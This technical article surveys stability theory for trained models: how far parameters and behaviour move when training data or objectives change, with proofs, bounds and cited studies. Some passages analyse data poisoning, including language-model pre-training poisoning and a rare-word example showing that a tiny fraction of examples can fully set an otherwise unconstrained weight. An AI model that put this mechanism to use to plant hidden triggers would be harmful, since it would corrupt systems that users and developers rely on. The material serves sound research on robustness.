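# Stability of trained model parameters under changes to the training objective or data

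## What it means for a trained model to be stable

In machine learning, the stability of a training procedure is how little its result changes when the training data or the training objective changes slightly. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make some measure of error small. Stability matters in practice because training data nearly always contain mistakes, and an outsider can sometimes add more on purpose.

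"Result" can mean the parameter values that training returns or the finished model's behaviour, meaning its outputs on the inputs it receives. A theorem can bound the change in either for every case its assumptions cover, an approximation can predict the change, and an experiment can measure it in a particular case.

### Two runs with one difference

Let θ stand for the parameters and z for a training example. The loss ℓ(θ; z) is the model's error on that example, and the objective is the average loss over all n examples:

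F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The gradient ∇F(θ) contains the slope of F with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − α∇F(θ), where α is the step size. With a single parameter, F is a curve, and each update moves θ downhill by an amount proportional to the slope at that point. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of one example, or of a small batch, instead of the average over all examples. Each step then takes little computation but is noisy, and the result depends on the order in which the examples are used.

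Two training runs on identical data would end at different parameters if they started from different random values or used the examples in a different order. The standard comparison therefore gives both runs the same starting parameters and order of examples, and changes only one thing, such as a wrong label. London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, makes this precise by splitting SGD into a random draw of a sequence of example indices and a deterministic calculation that follows the sequence. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used this comparison in their experiments, training neural networks with the same random seed on two datasets that differed in a single example.

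Most results about such pairs of runs depend on a few properties of the loss. The definitions below follow Hardt and colleagues, with μ in place of their γ.

| Term | Condition | Picture with one parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | F(u) ≥ F(v) + ∇F(v)·(u − v) for all u, v | A bowl, perhaps with a flat floor. The curve never dips below any of its tangent lines. |
| Strong convexity (μ) | The same, with (μ/2)‖u − v‖² added on the right | A bowl that curves upward at least as much as a fixed parabola, so it has a single lowest point. |
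| Smoothness (β) | ‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ | The slope changes gradually. A V-shaped curve fails, because its slope jumps at the corner. |
| Gradient bound (L) | ‖∇ℓ(θ; z)‖ ≤ L for every θ and z | The curve for any one example is nowhere steeper than L. |
| Hessian (H) | The matrix of second derivatives of F | A single number, the rate at which the slope changes: large in a narrow valley, near zero on a plain, negative on a hilltop. |

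For a strongly convex and smooth loss, the eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between μ and β. Strong convexity and a gradient bound cannot both hold over all parameter values, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit away from the minimum. Hardt and colleagues therefore confine the parameters to a ball of limited radius. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so the first two rows of the table are an idealisation for such models.

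### Every change as a gradient gap

The one thing that changes between the runs may be a single example among n. It may be a fraction ε of the data, as when a careless annotator mislabels one item in fifty. Or it may be the objective itself, as when a developer adds a penalty or rewrites a reward. A common measure covers all of these cases. Gradient descent responds to an objective only through its gradient, so the relevant difference between objectives F and F′ is their gradient gap at the same parameters:

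g(θ) = ‖∇F(θ) − ∇F′(θ)‖

If F′ differs from F in one replaced example, all the other terms of the two averages cancel:

g(θ) = (1/n)‖∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ′)‖ ≤ 2L/n

The gap is largest when the two gradients both have the maximum size L and point in opposite directions. Replacing εn examples adds εn such terms, so the gap is at most 2εL. In a dataset of a million examples, the gap is at most 0.000002L after replacing one example and at most 0.02L after replacing one per cent of them.

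The gap caused by changing the objective has no factor of 1/n, so it does not shrink as the amount of data grows. Adding a penalty λP(θ) creates a gap of λ‖∇P(θ)‖. For weight decay, a common penalty with P(θ) = ½‖θ‖², the gap is λ‖θ‖. The same expression applies to reinforcement learning, where training increases a reward and the two gradients are those of the expected reward under the old and new reward functions.

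When two SGD runs use datasets of n examples that differ in only one, most steps process the same example in both runs. Each step has a 1/n probability of using the replaced example, and the two updates can then differ by up to 2αL, where α is the step size and L bounds the gradient norm. Hardt and colleagues calculate that the replaced example therefore adds at most 2αL/n to the expected gap per step. The final effect on the parameters depends on the curvature of the loss if training reaches the minimum, and on the number and size of the steps if it stops earlier.

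### Argument stability and uniform stability

Let A(S) be the parameters that a training procedure A returns on dataset S, and call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one example. The procedure has argument stability δ if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′,

E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ δ

where E averages over the random order that the two runs share. ("Argument" is the mathematician's word for the input of a function; here the parameters are the input of the loss.) The procedure has uniform stability γ if, for every pair of neighbours and every possible example z,

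|E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)]| ≤ γ

The test example z need not belong to either dataset. A gradient bound turns the first property into the second in one line. If no loss curve is steeper than L, then

|ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ′; z)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖, and so γ ≤ Lδ

Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) named argument stability in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, where they defined it for linear predictors and pointed out that the converse implication need not hold. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) use the version above, for parameter vectors, in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. They note that earlier proofs used the idea implicitly, by bounding the parameter distance and then multiplying by L.

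Zhang's lecture notes *Algorithmic Stability* illustrate both quantities with the example of estimating an average from n data vectors of length at most B. The loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and a data vector, and a penalty of strength λ applies to the size of the estimate. The best estimate is the sample mean divided by 1 + λ. Replacing one vector moves this estimate by at most 2B/((1 + λ)n) and changes the loss on any example by at most 6B²/((1 + λ)n). More data or a stronger penalty makes both bounds smaller.

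The definitions apply to all pairs of neighbours, including those where an attacker chose the replacement example. They also limit the effect of larger changes, since replacing k examples one after another moves the parameters by at most kδ. When δ is proportional to 1/n, as in Zhang's example, the bound for corrupting a fraction ε of the data is proportional to ε, whatever the size of the dataset.

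### Why learning theorists wanted stability

Researchers first studied stability mainly to bound the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones, rather than to deal with corrupted data. This gap can be large, since a model that has merely memorised its training examples can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The usual bounds depended on the size of the set of functions the training procedure could choose from. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, instead analysed how strongly the procedure's output depends on each item of its input, an approach borrowed from sensitivity analysis in engineering and statistics. They credit the first results of this kind to Rogers, Devroye and Wagner, who in the 1970s studied the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new point by the labels of the training points closest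 to it. The set of functions this method can produce is too rich for the size-based theory to give any bound, but each training point affects only the predictions near it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability in terms of removing a training example. The definition above uses replacement, which is the same as removing one example and adding another, so their constant doubles.

The proof that a stable procedure generalises takes a few lines. This is Hardt and colleagues' version for randomised procedures. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a training set and z₁′, …, zₙ′ be n spare examples, all drawn independently from the same source. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′.

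1. The expected training loss is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)], the loss on an example that was in the training set.
2. Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ come from the same source, exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was. Hence E[ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ′)].
3. The example zᵢ′ played no part in training A(S), so the expected loss on new data is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S); zᵢ′)].
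4. The expected losses in steps 2 and 3 concern the same example, zᵢ′, and two models whose training sets differ in one place. Uniform stability limits their difference to γ.

Expected training loss and expected loss on new data therefore differ by at most γ.

This guarantee holds on average over possible training sets, and the guarantee for a single training set is weaker. Zhang's notes show that, for losses between 0 and M, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most γ + (γn + M)√(2 ln(1/p)/n), with probability at least 1 − p. With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and γ = 1/n, the average gap is at most 0.0001, but the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.05. The second term goes to zero as n grows only if γ shrinks faster than 1/√n.

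The argument also requires the training examples and the new ones to come from the same source, a condition that an attacker who plants examples violates. The bounds δ and γ still hold in that case because they don't depend on the source, but we can no longer conclude that training error predicts error on clean data.

A model can generalise well without being uniformly stable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that an averaged form of stability equals the generalisation gap, while uniform stability, which uses worst cases instead of averages, only gives an upper bound on the gap. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) presents a version of SGD that is stable only in this averaged sense.

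### When parameter distance and behaviour come apart

The inequality γ ≤ Lδ uses the parameter distance δ to bound the behavioural difference γ. Two neural networks may behave identically even when their parameters are far apart, and if L is large, a small parameter distance may still allow a large difference in behaviour.

A network with one hidden layer computes Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where hidden neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, an offset bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, along with their parameters, only reorders the sum, so every output stays the same even though the parameter vector may change greatly. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such orderings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a second symmetry. If σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, as with the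 widely used ReLU function, then multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by c and dividing aⱼ by c also leaves the output unchanged. Because c can be arbitrarily large, two networks that compute the same function can have parameters that are arbitrarily far apart.

Part of the distance between separately trained networks comes only from the order of their neurons, which doesn't affect what the networks compute. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the neurons of one network to match another as closely as possible. For two independently trained image classifiers, the loss then did not rise anywhere along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. Starting both runs from the same parameters removes much of the ambiguity about which neurons correspond, because each neuron starts out identical in both runs.

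Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured the distance between networks in both parameters and outputs. They calculated output distance by averaging the squared difference between two networks' outputs over a set of inputs, and found that a few hundred inputs gave an estimate within a few per cent. When they trained one image classifier from three random starting points, the parameters began far apart and moved further apart, while the functions began nearly the same, followed almost the same path early in training, and separated only later. Within a single run, the parameter distance between successive passes through the data was mostly negatively correlated with the change in outputs. Hardt and colleagues compared pairs of runs that shared a seed and differed in one example, and found that parameter distance and the gap between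 training and test error often rose together. Parameter distance seems to be more useful for comparing matched runs than unrelated ones.

The opposite failure, a small move with a large effect, occurs in full-sized language models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect. A weight's size did not predict its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could be zeroed without harm, were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where zeroing two critical weights cut accuracy from 60.6 to 27.0 per cent. Because the weights were edited by hand, these results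 show that a small move can have a large effect, but not how often a change in the training data causes such a move.

In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) copied a small trained network and continued training the two copies on the same inputs with different labels. One copy learned to keep a promise when doing so conflicted with helping more people, and the other learned to help more people. Moving the first copy's parameters three-quarters of the way towards the second's made it choose the larger group in 97.5 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 2.0 per cent for random moves of the same length. The networks had 322 parameters and the test cases were synthetic, so the percentages will not carry over to large models, but the reason for the difference probably does. Changed labels act on a model through the gradient of its loss, which is concentrated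 in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive, whereas a random move is spread over all directions. Adding random noise to a model's parameters therefore probably understates the effect of an equally long move caused by altered data.

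## How far the best parameters move when the loss changes

If training always reaches the exact minimum of its objective, and there is only one minimum, the starting point, step size and order of the examples don't affect the final parameters. The distance between two trained models then depends only on the shapes of their objectives. Hardt and colleagues note that stability results before theirs generally applied only to exact minimisers. Real training runs usually stop short of the minimum, but the effect of curvature on this distance is easiest to see when training reaches the minimum exactly.

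### The gradient-gap bound

Let θ* be the minimiser of F and θ′ the minimiser of F′. If F is strongly convex with constant μ, then

‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ g(θ′)/μ, where g(θ′) = ‖∇F(θ′) − ∇F′(θ′)‖

The proof takes three lines.

1. Write the strong-convexity inequality for θ′ and θ*, write it again with the two points exchanged, and add: (∇F(θ′) − ∇F(θ*))·(θ′ − θ*) ≥ μ‖θ′ − θ*‖².
2. The gradients ∇F(θ*) and ∇F′(θ′) are both zero, so the left side equals (∇F(θ′) − ∇F′(θ′))·(θ′ − θ*).
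3. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so g(θ′)‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≥ μ‖θ′ − θ*‖². Divide by μ‖θ′ − θ*‖.

With one parameter, the slope of F is zero at θ* and changes by at least μ per unit of distance, so at distance d from θ* its size is at least μd. The slope of F′ is zero at θ′, so the gap between the two slopes at θ′ is just the slope of F there.

This proof appears in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), a paper on training classifiers while protecting the privacy of the people in the data. The paper's lemma assumes that both objectives are strongly convex and takes the largest gap over all parameter values, but the proof uses only the strong convexity of F and the gap at θ′.

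Exchanging the roles of F and F′ gives a version that a developer can use before retraining. If the new objective F′ is μ-strongly convex, the parameters move by at most ‖∇F′(θ*)‖/μ, and computing this gradient at the existing parameters θ* takes one pass through the new data. Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, prove a more general lemma. They summarise it as requiring that the objectives or their gradients be close and that at least one objective have a sharp minimum.

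The loss on each example need not be convex. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, give the loss ½(θ − y)² − xθ², where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When x = +1, this loss curves downward. Averaging over x removes the second term and leaves a parabola with μ = 1.

No smaller constant would work in general, because adding cθ to the parabola ½μθ² changes the slope by c everywhere and moves the minimum by exactly c/μ.

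### From gradient gaps to numbers of examples

Replacing one example out of n changes the gradient by at most 2L/n, so the minimiser moves by at most 2L/(μn). Replacing k examples moves it by at most 2Lk/(μn), or 2Lε/μ for a fraction ε = k/n. With L = 1, μ = 0.01 and a million examples, replacing one example moves the parameters by at most 0.0002, and replacing one per cent of the data moves them by at most 2.

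The gap matters only at one minimiser, so L need only bound the gradients there, and this bound does not conflict with strong convexity here. Wilson and colleagues likewise find they can drop the usual assumption of a bounded parameter space.

The bound for adding or deleting an example is half the bound for replacing one. At the minimum for the remaining n − 1 examples, their gradients cancel, so the gradient of the full objective is just the deleted example's gradient divided by n. The parameters therefore move at most L/(μn). *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses the looser bound 2L/(μn) in a method for removing a person's data from a trained model. Because the new minimum is close to the old one, a few gradient steps from the old parameters bring the model near it, and random noise then hides the remaining distance. The method in the 2009 privacy paper also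 adds noise in proportion to the bound, so that the published parameters reveal little about any one record.

### When only the loss values agree

Sometimes we know only that two objectives give similar scores. Suppose F and F′ differ by at most τ at every parameter value. Then

F(θ′) ≤ F′(θ′) + τ ≤ F′(θ*) + τ ≤ F(θ*) + 2τ

The middle step holds because θ′ minimises F′. Strong convexity makes F(θ′) exceed F(θ*) by at least (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ*‖², and combining the two inequalities gives

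‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ 2√(τ/μ)

If both objectives are strongly convex, the lemma of Wilson and colleagues improves this to √(2τ/μ). *Private estimation algorithms for stochastic block models and mixture models* (2023) gives a similar result, √(12τ/μ), for problems where the set of allowed parameters also changes with the data.

The square root makes these bounds much weaker for small changes. With μ = 1, a gradient gap of at most 0.0001 limits the minimiser's movement to 0.0001, while a gap of the same size in the loss values limits it only to 0.02. This is because a parabola is nearly flat around its minimum. The curve ½μθ² stays within 2τ of its minimum for a distance of 2√(τ/μ) on either side. Raising the loss by τ around the old minimum and lowering it by τ in a narrow dent elsewhere can put the new minimum almost anywhere in that range. Such a dent changes the loss values very little but has steep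 sides, so a bound on the gradient gap rules it out.

### A first-order formula for mixed data

The bounds above give a maximum distance and no direction. For a small change we can calculate both approximately. Let F be the average loss on clean data and Q the average loss on some other data, such as mislabelled or malicious examples. If a fraction ε of the training data comes from the second source, the objective is (1 − ε)F + εQ. Its minimiser θ_ε satisfies

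∇F(θ_ε) + ε(∇Q(θ_ε) − ∇F(θ_ε)) = 0

Near the clean minimum θ*, the first term is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H is the Hessian of F at θ*. The bracket is approximately the vector g = ∇Q(θ*) − ∇F(θ*), the difference between the two gradients at the clean minimum. Solving for the shift gives

θ_ε − θ* = −εH⁻¹g + O(ε²)

Since ∇F(θ*) is zero, g is the average gradient of the other data at the clean minimum. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of g by the curvature in its direction.

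Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove the formula for losses that equal their Taylor series near θ* and have a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues there. The loss need not be convex elsewhere, but the result describes only the stationary point near θ* and does not rule out a lower minimum farther away. Influence functions apply the same approximation to individual training examples.

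The formula is accurate when ε is small enough that the other data barely change the curvature of the loss. If F = ½θ² and Q = 5(θ − 1)², for example, the other data have ten times the curvature of the clean data. The formula gives a shift of 10ε, and the exact shift is 10ε/(1 + 9ε). At ε = 0.01, these are 0.100 and 0.092. At ε = 0.1, they are 1.00 and 0.53, because the formula accounts for the change in slope but not the change in curvature.

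For the simpler case where the change adds the same vector a to the gradient everywhere, *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) gives an explicit bound on the prediction's error. Let s = ‖H⁻¹a‖ be the predicted distance, and let T bound the third derivative of F (how fast the curvature changes) within 1.5s of the minimum. If Ts is below 4μ/9, the error is at most 3Ts²/(4μ), so halving the change cuts this bound to a quarter.

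The formula also implies that the average clean loss rises by only about (ε²/2) g·H⁻¹g, because that loss has zero slope at θ*. Reducing the contamination tenfold should reduce the parameters' movement tenfold and the rise in average clean loss a hundredfold, though the language models that Halder and colleagues trained followed non-integer powers of ε instead. The loss on a single input usually has a slope at θ*, so it can change in proportion to ε. A small contamination can therefore affect particular answers much more than it affects the average score.

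### One gap, two very different movements

Consider an objective with two parameters and curvatures of 1 and 0.01:

F(θ) = ½θ₁² + ½(0.01)θ₂²

Adding 0.01θ₁ to the loss changes its gradient by 0.01. The curvature along θ₁ is 1, so the minimum moves by 0.01/1 = 0.01. Adding 0.01θ₂ instead changes the gradient by the same amount, but the curvature along θ₂ is 0.01, so the minimum moves by 0.01/0.01 = 1. Moving to the new minimum raises the original loss by 0.00005 in the first case and by 0.005 in the second.

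The gradient-gap bound uses the smallest curvature, μ = 0.01, so it allows a movement of 1 in both cases. This limit is exact for θ₂ but a hundred times too large for θ₁, because the bound has to hold for every change of a given size, including one along the flattest direction. The formula can be far more precise, but it requires knowing the direction of the change.

Large models seem to have many such flat directions. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvature spectrum of a language model with 168 million parameters, after rescaling the parameters as the optimiser does. Their estimate implies that the share of directions with curvature below a given level is roughly proportional to the cube root of that level, so lowering the level a thousandfold reduces the share only about tenfold. A bound based only on the smallest curvature would be extremely pessimistic for such a model. Finite training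 also makes little progress along the flattest directions, so the distance between exact minimisers can greatly exceed the distance between two models trained in practice.

### Small changes to all of the data

Counting replaced examples gives a loose bound when every example changes a little. If a recalibrated sensor shifts each measurement by 0.001, all n examples differ, so k = n and the bound 2Lk/(μn) becomes 2L/μ, however small the shift is.

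The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, handles this case. If each data distribution is a pile of sand spread over the possible data points, the distance W₁ between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. Shifting every measurement by 0.001 therefore gives a W₁ of 0.001 between the old and new distributions.

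Suppose that moving a data point z by one unit changes the gradient ∇ℓ(θ; z) by at most β_z. (This is smoothness in the data, whereas β describes smoothness in the parameters.) A transport plan matches each grain of sand in one pile with a destination in the other, and each matched pair has gradients that differ by at most β_z times the distance travelled. Averaging over the grains shows that the gradient gap is at most β_z W₁, and dividing by μ gives

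‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ (β_z/μ) W₁

For the recalibrated sensor, the bound is 0.001β_z/μ. The earlier bound is tighter when a few examples move very far, because W₁ grows with the distance and 2L/n does not.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein bound to study models that change the data they are later retrained on. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most s in Wasserstein distance, then retraining multiplies the difference between any two deployed models by at most sβ_z/μ. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single model if this factor is below 1, but may not converge otherwise. In the paper's simulation of loan applicants who adjust their credit records to suit a classifier, retraining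 converged when the applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly.

Data that do not respond to the model reduce the factor. Lee and Zrnic consider the case where a fraction a of the training data comes from an outside source. Only the rest of the data changes with the model, so the factor becomes (1 − a)sβ_z/μ. A loop with a factor of 1.5 has no guarantee, but making half of its data independent of the model lowers the factor to 0.75.

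### Flat directions

All of these bounds divide by μ, so they give no limit when μ is zero. The minimiser can then move a long way after an arbitrarily small change in the loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a loss proportional to yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1. The best θ is −1 when the average of y is positive and 1 when it is negative, so a change in that average from 0.001 to −0.001 moves the minimiser across the whole allowed range. When y also responds to the deployed model, retraining can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response.

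Flat directions also arise when the training data contain no information about a parameter. Suppose a linear model has a weight w for a word that never occurs in the clean data, so the clean loss does not depend on w. Let a fraction ε of the examples contain the word, each with loss ½(w − 1)². The best w is then 1 for every ε above zero, so w moves just as far whether one example in a billion contains the word or half of them do.

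ReLU networks also have flat directions because of their rescaling symmetry. Rescaling the parameters traces a curve along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue and the gradient-gap bound never applies directly. Moving along this curve is harmless because it leaves the network's output unchanged, whereas moving the weight w in the previous example changes the output whenever the word appears.

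Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² is a standard remedy, which raises the loss's curvature by λ in every direction. In the rare-word example, the best weight w becomes ε/(ε + λ). With λ = 0.01, a fraction ε of 0.0001 moves w only to about 0.01, but a fraction of 0.1 still moves it to about 0.91.

The penalty pulls the parameters away from the values that fit the data best. Neel and colleagues note that a stronger penalty makes the minimiser less sensitive to each example but worse at the original task. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) quantifies this trade-off for convex losses with L = 1 and parameters within a unit ball. The penalty gives uniform stability of 1/(λn), but the best expected error on new data requires uniform stability of order 1/√n, which corresponds to λ of order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the stability and λ are both around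 0.01. A developer who wants the most accurate model must therefore accept much more sensitivity than the 0.0001 that a fixed penalty of λ = 1 would give.

### More than one valley

Strong convexity also fails when the objective has several minima. Consider

F(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + hθ

With h = 0, the curve has two equally deep valleys at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a hill of height 1 between them. A small positive h makes the left valley deeper, and a small negative h makes the right one deeper. As h passes from −0.001 to 0.001, the global minimiser jumps from about 1 to about −1. The gradients of the two objectives differ by only 0.002, and making that difference smaller would not shorten the jump.

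The bottom of each valley hardly moves. The curvature there is about 8, so the first-order formula correctly predicts a shift of 0.002/8 = 0.00025. The gradient-gap bound also holds within a valley, because its proof requires curvature of at least μ only on the straight line between the two points it compares.

Gradient descent with small steps stays in the valley where it starts. A run that begins at θ = 0.9 ends near 1 for both values of h, even though for h = 0.001 the lowest point is on the other side of the hill. The right-hand valley lasts until h reaches about 1.54, when its lowest point has moved to θ = 0.58 and the curvature there has fallen to zero. For any larger h the valley is gone, and the same run ends near −1.15.

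A small change in h can still have a large effect, depending on where training starts. The top of the hill lies at about h/4, so it moves from −0.00025 to 0.00025 as h changes from −0.001 to 0.001. Two runs that start at θ = 0, one with each value of h, therefore descend on opposite sides and finish a distance of 2 apart. If the two runs share a starting point outside that interval, they finish in the same valley.

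## How a difference grows during gradient descent

Most training runs stop before they reach a minimum, so bounds on exact minimisers do not apply to them directly. Hardt and colleagues compare two matched runs step by step, using datasets that differ in one example. Let δₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps, with δ₀ = 0. A bound on how much one step can increase this distance, applied at each of the T steps, limits the final distance δ_T.

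### The growth recursion

An SGD step on example z moves the parameters from θ to G(θ) = θ − α∇ℓ(θ; z). When both runs process the same example, they apply the same map G to two different points. The expansion factor η is the most by which G can multiply the distance between two points, so a shared example gives

δₜ₊₁ ≤ ηδₜ

When the step falls on the changed example, the second run applies a different map G′. The distance from G(θ) to G′(θ′) is at most the distance from G(θ) to G(θ′), plus the distance from G(θ′) to G′(θ′). The first part is at most ηδₜ. The second is α times the difference between two gradients at the same point, which is at most 2αL. Hence

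δₜ₊₁ ≤ ηδₜ + 2αL

The factor η depends on the curvature of the loss. With one parameter and constant curvature h, the slopes at two points a distance δ apart differ by hδ, so a step multiplies the distance by |1 − αh|. In a bowl, the run farther from the bottom takes the larger step towards it, and the gap closes. Near the top of a hill, the run farther from the top takes the larger step away from it, and the gap widens. With many parameters, the worst direction determines η:

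- If the loss on each example is strongly convex and smooth, h lies between μ and β. For α ≤ 1/β, the factor is 1 − αμ, and each shared example brings the runs closer together.
- If the loss is only convex and smooth, h can be as low as zero. For α ≤ 2/β, the factor is 1, and a shared example never increases the distance.
- If the loss is smooth but not convex, h can be as low as −β. The factor is 1 + αβ, and every shared example may push the runs apart.

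The limits on the step size α prevent overshooting. In a bowl with curvature β, a step size above 2/β moves each run past the bottom to a higher point on the other side, which increases the distance between the runs.

### Solving the recursion

When SGD picks examples at random, it uses the changed one with probability 1/n, so the expected distance satisfies

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ η E δₜ + 2αL/n

Under strong convexity, each addition of 2αL/n shrinks by the factor 1 − αμ at every later step. The additions form a geometric series whose sum is at most (2αL/n)/(αμ), so

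E δ_T ≤ 2L/(μn)

This equals the bound for exact minimisers, and it holds after any number of steps. Projecting the parameters back onto a ball after each step keeps L finite. This does not affect the argument, because projection onto a convex set never moves two points farther apart.

For convex losses, nothing shrinks the additions, and they accumulate:

E δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ αₜ

With a constant step size, the bound is 2αLT/n, which grows in proportion to the length of training. Multiplying either bound by L gives a bound on uniform stability.

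For a smooth loss without convexity, later steps can amplify each addition. A constant step size then gives

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn))((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1)

where the superscript T is the number of steps.

### A numerical example

With L = 1, α = 0.01, β = 10, n = 50,000 and T = 100,000 (two passes through the data), the bound for a convex loss is 2 × 0.01 × 100,000/50,000 = 0.04. If the loss is also strongly convex with μ = 0.1, the bound is 2/(0.1 × 50,000) = 0.0004.

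In the convex case, each use of the changed example adds at most 2αL = 0.02 to the distance between the two runs, so two passes over the data add at most 0.04. This limit holds for every run if SGD shuffles the data and goes through them in order, but only on average if it draws examples at random. With random draws, SGD never uses the changed example in about 14 per cent of cases, and the two runs finish identical. In about 2 per cent of cases it uses the example six or more times, and the limit is at least 0.12.

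Without convexity, each step may multiply the distance between the two runs by 1.1. The bound from this recursion passes 1 after about 130 steps and 700 after 200. Each run also moves at most αL per step, so the two cannot be more than 2αLt apart after t steps. This second bound is tighter from about step 142 onwards, so the recursion doesn't help for the remaining 99,858 steps.

Replacing one per cent of the examples multiplies the first two bounds by 500, raising the strongly convex bound to 0.2 and the convex bound to 20.

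### Two different objectives

The same argument applies when the objective itself changes. Suppose one run follows F and the other follows F′, and their gradients differ by at most Δ at every point the second run visits. Each step then adds at most αΔ, with no factor of 1/n, because every step uses the changed objective:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ ηδₜ + αΔ

Only F needs to satisfy the curvature conditions, because η describes a step on F from two different points. Setting Δ = 2L/n recovers the bounds for one replaced example, but for full-batch gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over all examples at each step.

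| Loss | Factor η | One replaced example | Gradient gap of at most Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, α ≤ 1/β | 1 − αμ | 2L/(μn) | Δ/μ |
| Convex, α ≤ 2/β | 1 | 2αLT/n | αTΔ |
| Smooth only | 1 + αβ | (2L/(βn))((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1) | (Δ/β)((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1) |

With the step size and number of steps from the numerical example, a gap of 0.01 means the two sets of parameters can end up as far as 10 apart for a convex loss and 0.1 apart for a strongly convex one.

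### Non-convex losses with shrinking steps

Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by shrinking the step size as training proceeds, so that αₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. Their proof also uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they first use the changed example. The proof assumes losses between 0 and 1 and goes as follows.

1. Choose a step t₀. The chance of meeting the changed example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If that happens, the losses of the two final models can differ by at most 1.
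2. Otherwise the runs are still identical at step t₀, and the step sizes have become small. The expansion factors from step t to step T multiply to at most about (T/t)^(βc), which is a power of T instead of an exponential.
3. Adding up the contributions after t₀ gives an expected distance of at most (2L/(β(n − 1)))(T/t₀)^(βc). Multiplying by L converts this into a difference in loss.
4. A later t₀ raises the risk in step 1 and reduces the growth in step 3. The best choice gives uniform stability of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n.

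With the earlier values of L, β, n and T, and with c = 0.1, the best t₀ is about 141. Runs that use the example early and the later growth each contribute about 0.0028 to the bound, for a total of 0.0057. The bound limits the change in loss but not the distance between the parameters. For runs that use the example early, the proof gives no useful limit on that distance and relies on the losses being at most 1.

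The step sizes that keep the bound small also greatly slow training. Step sizes of 0.1/t add up to only about 1.2 over 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a constant step size of 0.01. Reaching a total of 1,000 would take roughly e^10,000 steps. In *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) make the general criticism that, with such small steps, training may need exponentially many steps before it provably gets near a point where the gradient is zero.

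Their alternative replaces convexity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − F*), where F* is the lowest value of F. A loss that satisfies it can be non-convex, but its gradient vanishes only at global minima. For any procedure that reaches such a minimum, regardless of step size, removing one training example changes the expected loss on that example by at most 2L²/(μ(n − 1)). However, the global minima can form a flat valley, so the parameters may still move far along it.

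Zhu, Li and Liu (2024) note in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* that, for non-convex losses, existing bounds of order T/n mean little once the number of training steps T exceeds the number of examples n, as it does in any run of several passes.

### Can better proofs improve the bounds?

Some of these bounds are loose only because they cover the worst case, and no proof can improve them without further assumptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this in *Stability of SGD* using quadratic losses with a chosen curvature λ in the direction between the changed example and its replacement. In that direction, the expected distance almost exactly follows the recursion, in which each step multiplies it by 1 − αλ and adds a term proportional to α/n.

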